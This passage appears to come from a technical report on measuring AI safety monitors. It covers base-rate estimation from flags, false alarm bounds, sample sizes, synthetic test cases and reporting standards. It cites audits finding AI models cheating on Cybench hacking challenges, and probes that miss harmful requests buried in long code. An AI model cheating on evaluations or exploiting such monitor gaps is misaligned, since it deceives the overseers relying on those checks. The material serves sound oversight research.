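### Estimating the base rate from flags

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test in 1978. For a monitor, it is the threshold formula used earlier to estimate a new base rate without labels:

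base rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the monitor with 90% detection and 1% false alarms flags 1.5% of real traffic, the estimated event rate is 0.5/89, or 0.56%. If the false alarm rate in real traffic is actually 1.4%, the estimate falls to 0.1/88.6, or 0.11%, and at 1.5% it falls to zero. An error in the detection rate matters much less. With 70% detection instead of 90%, the first estimate would rise only to 0.72%.

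The developer therefore needs a very precise estimate of the false alarm rate. Suppose the developer found 100 false alarms in 10,000 harmless cases. The confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from 0.81% to 1.22%, so the base rate could be anywhere from 0.32% to 0.77%. To estimate a base rate to within 1 in 10,000 by this method, the developer would need nearly five million harmless cases just to measure the false alarm rate.

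Reviewing some of the flags is much cheaper. If the base rate is 0.56%, about 34% of the flags will be right, and if it is 0.11%, about 7% will be. A hundred reviews can easily tell these apart. The estimate is then:

base rate = flag rate × share of flags confirmed / detection rate

This version does not use the false alarm rate. It still needs the detection rate in real traffic, which requires a weighted audit that includes unflagged cases.

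A monitor's flag rate can exceed the base rate because false alarms add to it. At a base rate of 0.5%, the monitor above would flag 1.4% of transcripts, nearly three times the true figure. Some reports still treat the flag rate as a lower bound on the base rate because monitors miss cases, and AISI describes its cheating figures this way. It repeatedly revised its monitor to reduce false alarms and estimated the miss rate from cases that people had found, but its published results give neither the false alarm rate nor the miss rate. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every successful cheat that it reported from its own transcript reviews, so its figures do give a lower bound, apart from any mistakes by the reviewers.

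The choice of denominator can affect a reported rate as much as the choice of monitor. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis tested 22 models and found it in 37.1% of successful attempts, which is about 15% of all attempts because the models passed 41.5% of the time. The audits also used different models and methods, so we can't conclude from these rates that cheating became a hundred times more common.

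### Corrections for language-model judges

Lee and colleagues' correction for language-model judges, described earlier for graded answers, is the Rogan–Gladen formula in different notation. It is therefore just as sensitive to errors in the false alarm rate when events are rare.

Fiedler's warning about using one correction for several models is also more serious when the event is rare. Suppose a judge detects 90% of events in two models' runs, but its false alarm rate is 1.4% for the first model and 0.9% for the second. If it flags 1.5% of the first model's runs and 1.3% of the second's, the true rates are 0.11% and 0.45%. The second model has the higher true rate even though the judge flags it less often.

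*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids carrying error rates over from a test set. People label a random sample of the same traffic that the judge scores, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error in that sample:

base rate = flag rate in all traffic − (false alarms − misses) / sample size

With the usual monitor and a base rate of 0.56%, a labelled sample of 10,000 would contain about 99 false alarms and 6 misses. The estimate would be 1.5% − 0.93% = 0.57%, which is close to the base rate. But its standard error would be about 0.10 percentage points, compared with about 0.075 from counting the harmful cases in the same sample. The basic method is less precise than ignoring the judge in this example because most of the judge's flags are wrong. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving a noisy judge less weight.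 Labelling flagged and unflagged cases at different rates, as in the earlier audit, usually helps more.

### How many cases are enough

A monitor that raises no false alarms in testing may still raise many in use. If the true false alarm rate is F, the chance of seeing none in n independent harmless cases is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on F, which is close to 3/n. With no false alarms in 30,000 harmless cases, the bound is about 1 in 10,000. For ADR's 260 harmless tasks, it is 1.1%.

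Any false alarm increases the number of cases needed:

| False alarms found | Harmless cases needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

If harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases, even a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 is not especially low. A monitor with that rate that detects 90% of harmful cases would be right in slightly under half of its flags.

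The bound holds only if the developer chose the threshold before looking at these cases, because anyone can get zero false alarms by setting the threshold just above the highest harmless score. The cases should also be independent. If 30,000 transcripts come from 300 users doing repetitive work, the effective sample size is smaller.

If the cases treated as harmless are a random sample of real traffic, a few may be harmful. A sample of 30,000 transcripts would contain about three harmful ones at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Someone should read every flagged transcript in the sample before counting it as a false alarm, which is little work when the monitor flags so few.

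Estimating a detection rate takes fewer cases, but they must be harmful ones, which are hard to find. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 82% to 95%. For ADR's 28 out of 42, the interval is about 50% to 80%. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts is harmful, a developer would have to sample about a million at random to collect 100 harmful ones. Most developers therefore write the harmful cases themselves or have a language model generate them.

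### Why synthetic harmful cases can mislead

Synthetic cases estimate p(f|x=1) for the harm that their writers imagined. The first difference from real traffic is usually the mix of types. ADR caught all 5 attacks that bypassed security controls but only 1 of the 5 that abused permissions. The overall detection rate is a weighted average:

detection rate = Σ (share of harmful cases of each type) × (detection rate for that type)

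If half of the real attacks abused permissions, and the other half had the same mix as the rest of the test, ADR's detection rate would be about 46% instead of 67%. The test had only five attacks of each of these types, so this is an illustration and not a forecast. In live use, ADR's true alerts were most often about employees' passwords and other credentials that had left the company by accident. Most other kinds of attack were extremely rare among these alerts.

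How often a monitor misses a harmful request can depend more on the surrounding text than on the type of request. Kramár and colleagues tested another probe, a standard design trained on short prompts, that missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of harmful requests placed in very long passages of code. The selected probe missed 3% of the long ones. A developer who tested only short synthetic attacks would have thought the standard probe nearly as good as the selected one.

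Synthetic cases can be easier or harder to catch than real ones, and it is hard to guess which without real cases. A writer testing a monitor may produce subtler examples than most users would, in which case the test understates the detection rate. Cases written by a model may share phrases that make them easier to catch, particularly if the same model wrote the monitor's training data, in which case the test overstates the rate.

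Harmless test cases can have the same problem. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate new harmless tasks for ADR-Bench. ADR raised no false alarms on the benchmark, but in live use many false alarms came from long sessions involving large codebases. Synthetic harmless cases are easier to avoid than synthetic harmful ones, because nearly all real traffic is harmless and a developer can sample it directly.

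A few real harmful cases are enough for a rough check of a detection rate measured on synthetic cases. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of synthetic cases but flagged only six of ten real cases found by an audit. If its detection rate on real cases were also 90%, it would catch six or fewer out of ten only about 1.3% of the time. As with a library of known incidents, the audit must find its cases without relying on the monitor's flags.

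### What a monitor report should contain

A complete report lets the reader rebuild the joint distribution for the traffic in which the operator will use the monitor.

| Part of the report | What it should give |
|---|---|
| Event and unit | What counts as harmful, who decides, and whether a case is a message, a session or a user |
| Version and threshold | The model, prompt and threshold tested, and whether the developer fixed the threshold beforehand |
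| p(f\|x=0) | False alarms and harmless cases as counts, for each kind of traffic, with an upper bound |
| p(f\|x=1) | Detections and harmful cases as counts, by type of harm, with real and synthetic cases separate |
| p(x) | The base rate in the test set, and an estimate for real traffic with its method and interval |
| p(f) | The share of real traffic flagged, or the distribution of scores, over a stated period |
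| p(x\|f) | The share of reviewed flags that were right, and what reviewers found in a random sample of unflagged cases |
| Calibration | For graded scores, the frequency of harm in each score band at the real base rate |

A report should include all of these figures, even those that can be calculated from others, so that readers can check them against each other. Suppose a developer reports 90% detection and 1% false alarms from testing, a flag rate of 1.5% in real traffic, and reviews in which 10% of flags were right. The first three figures imply a base rate of 0.56% and that 34% of flags should be right. The reviews found only 10%, so at least one of the test rates does not hold in real traffic. If 10% of flags are right, correct flags make up 0.15% of traffic and false alarms 1.35%, so the false alarm rate is about a third higher than in the test. If detection is still 90%, the base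 rate is about 0.17%.
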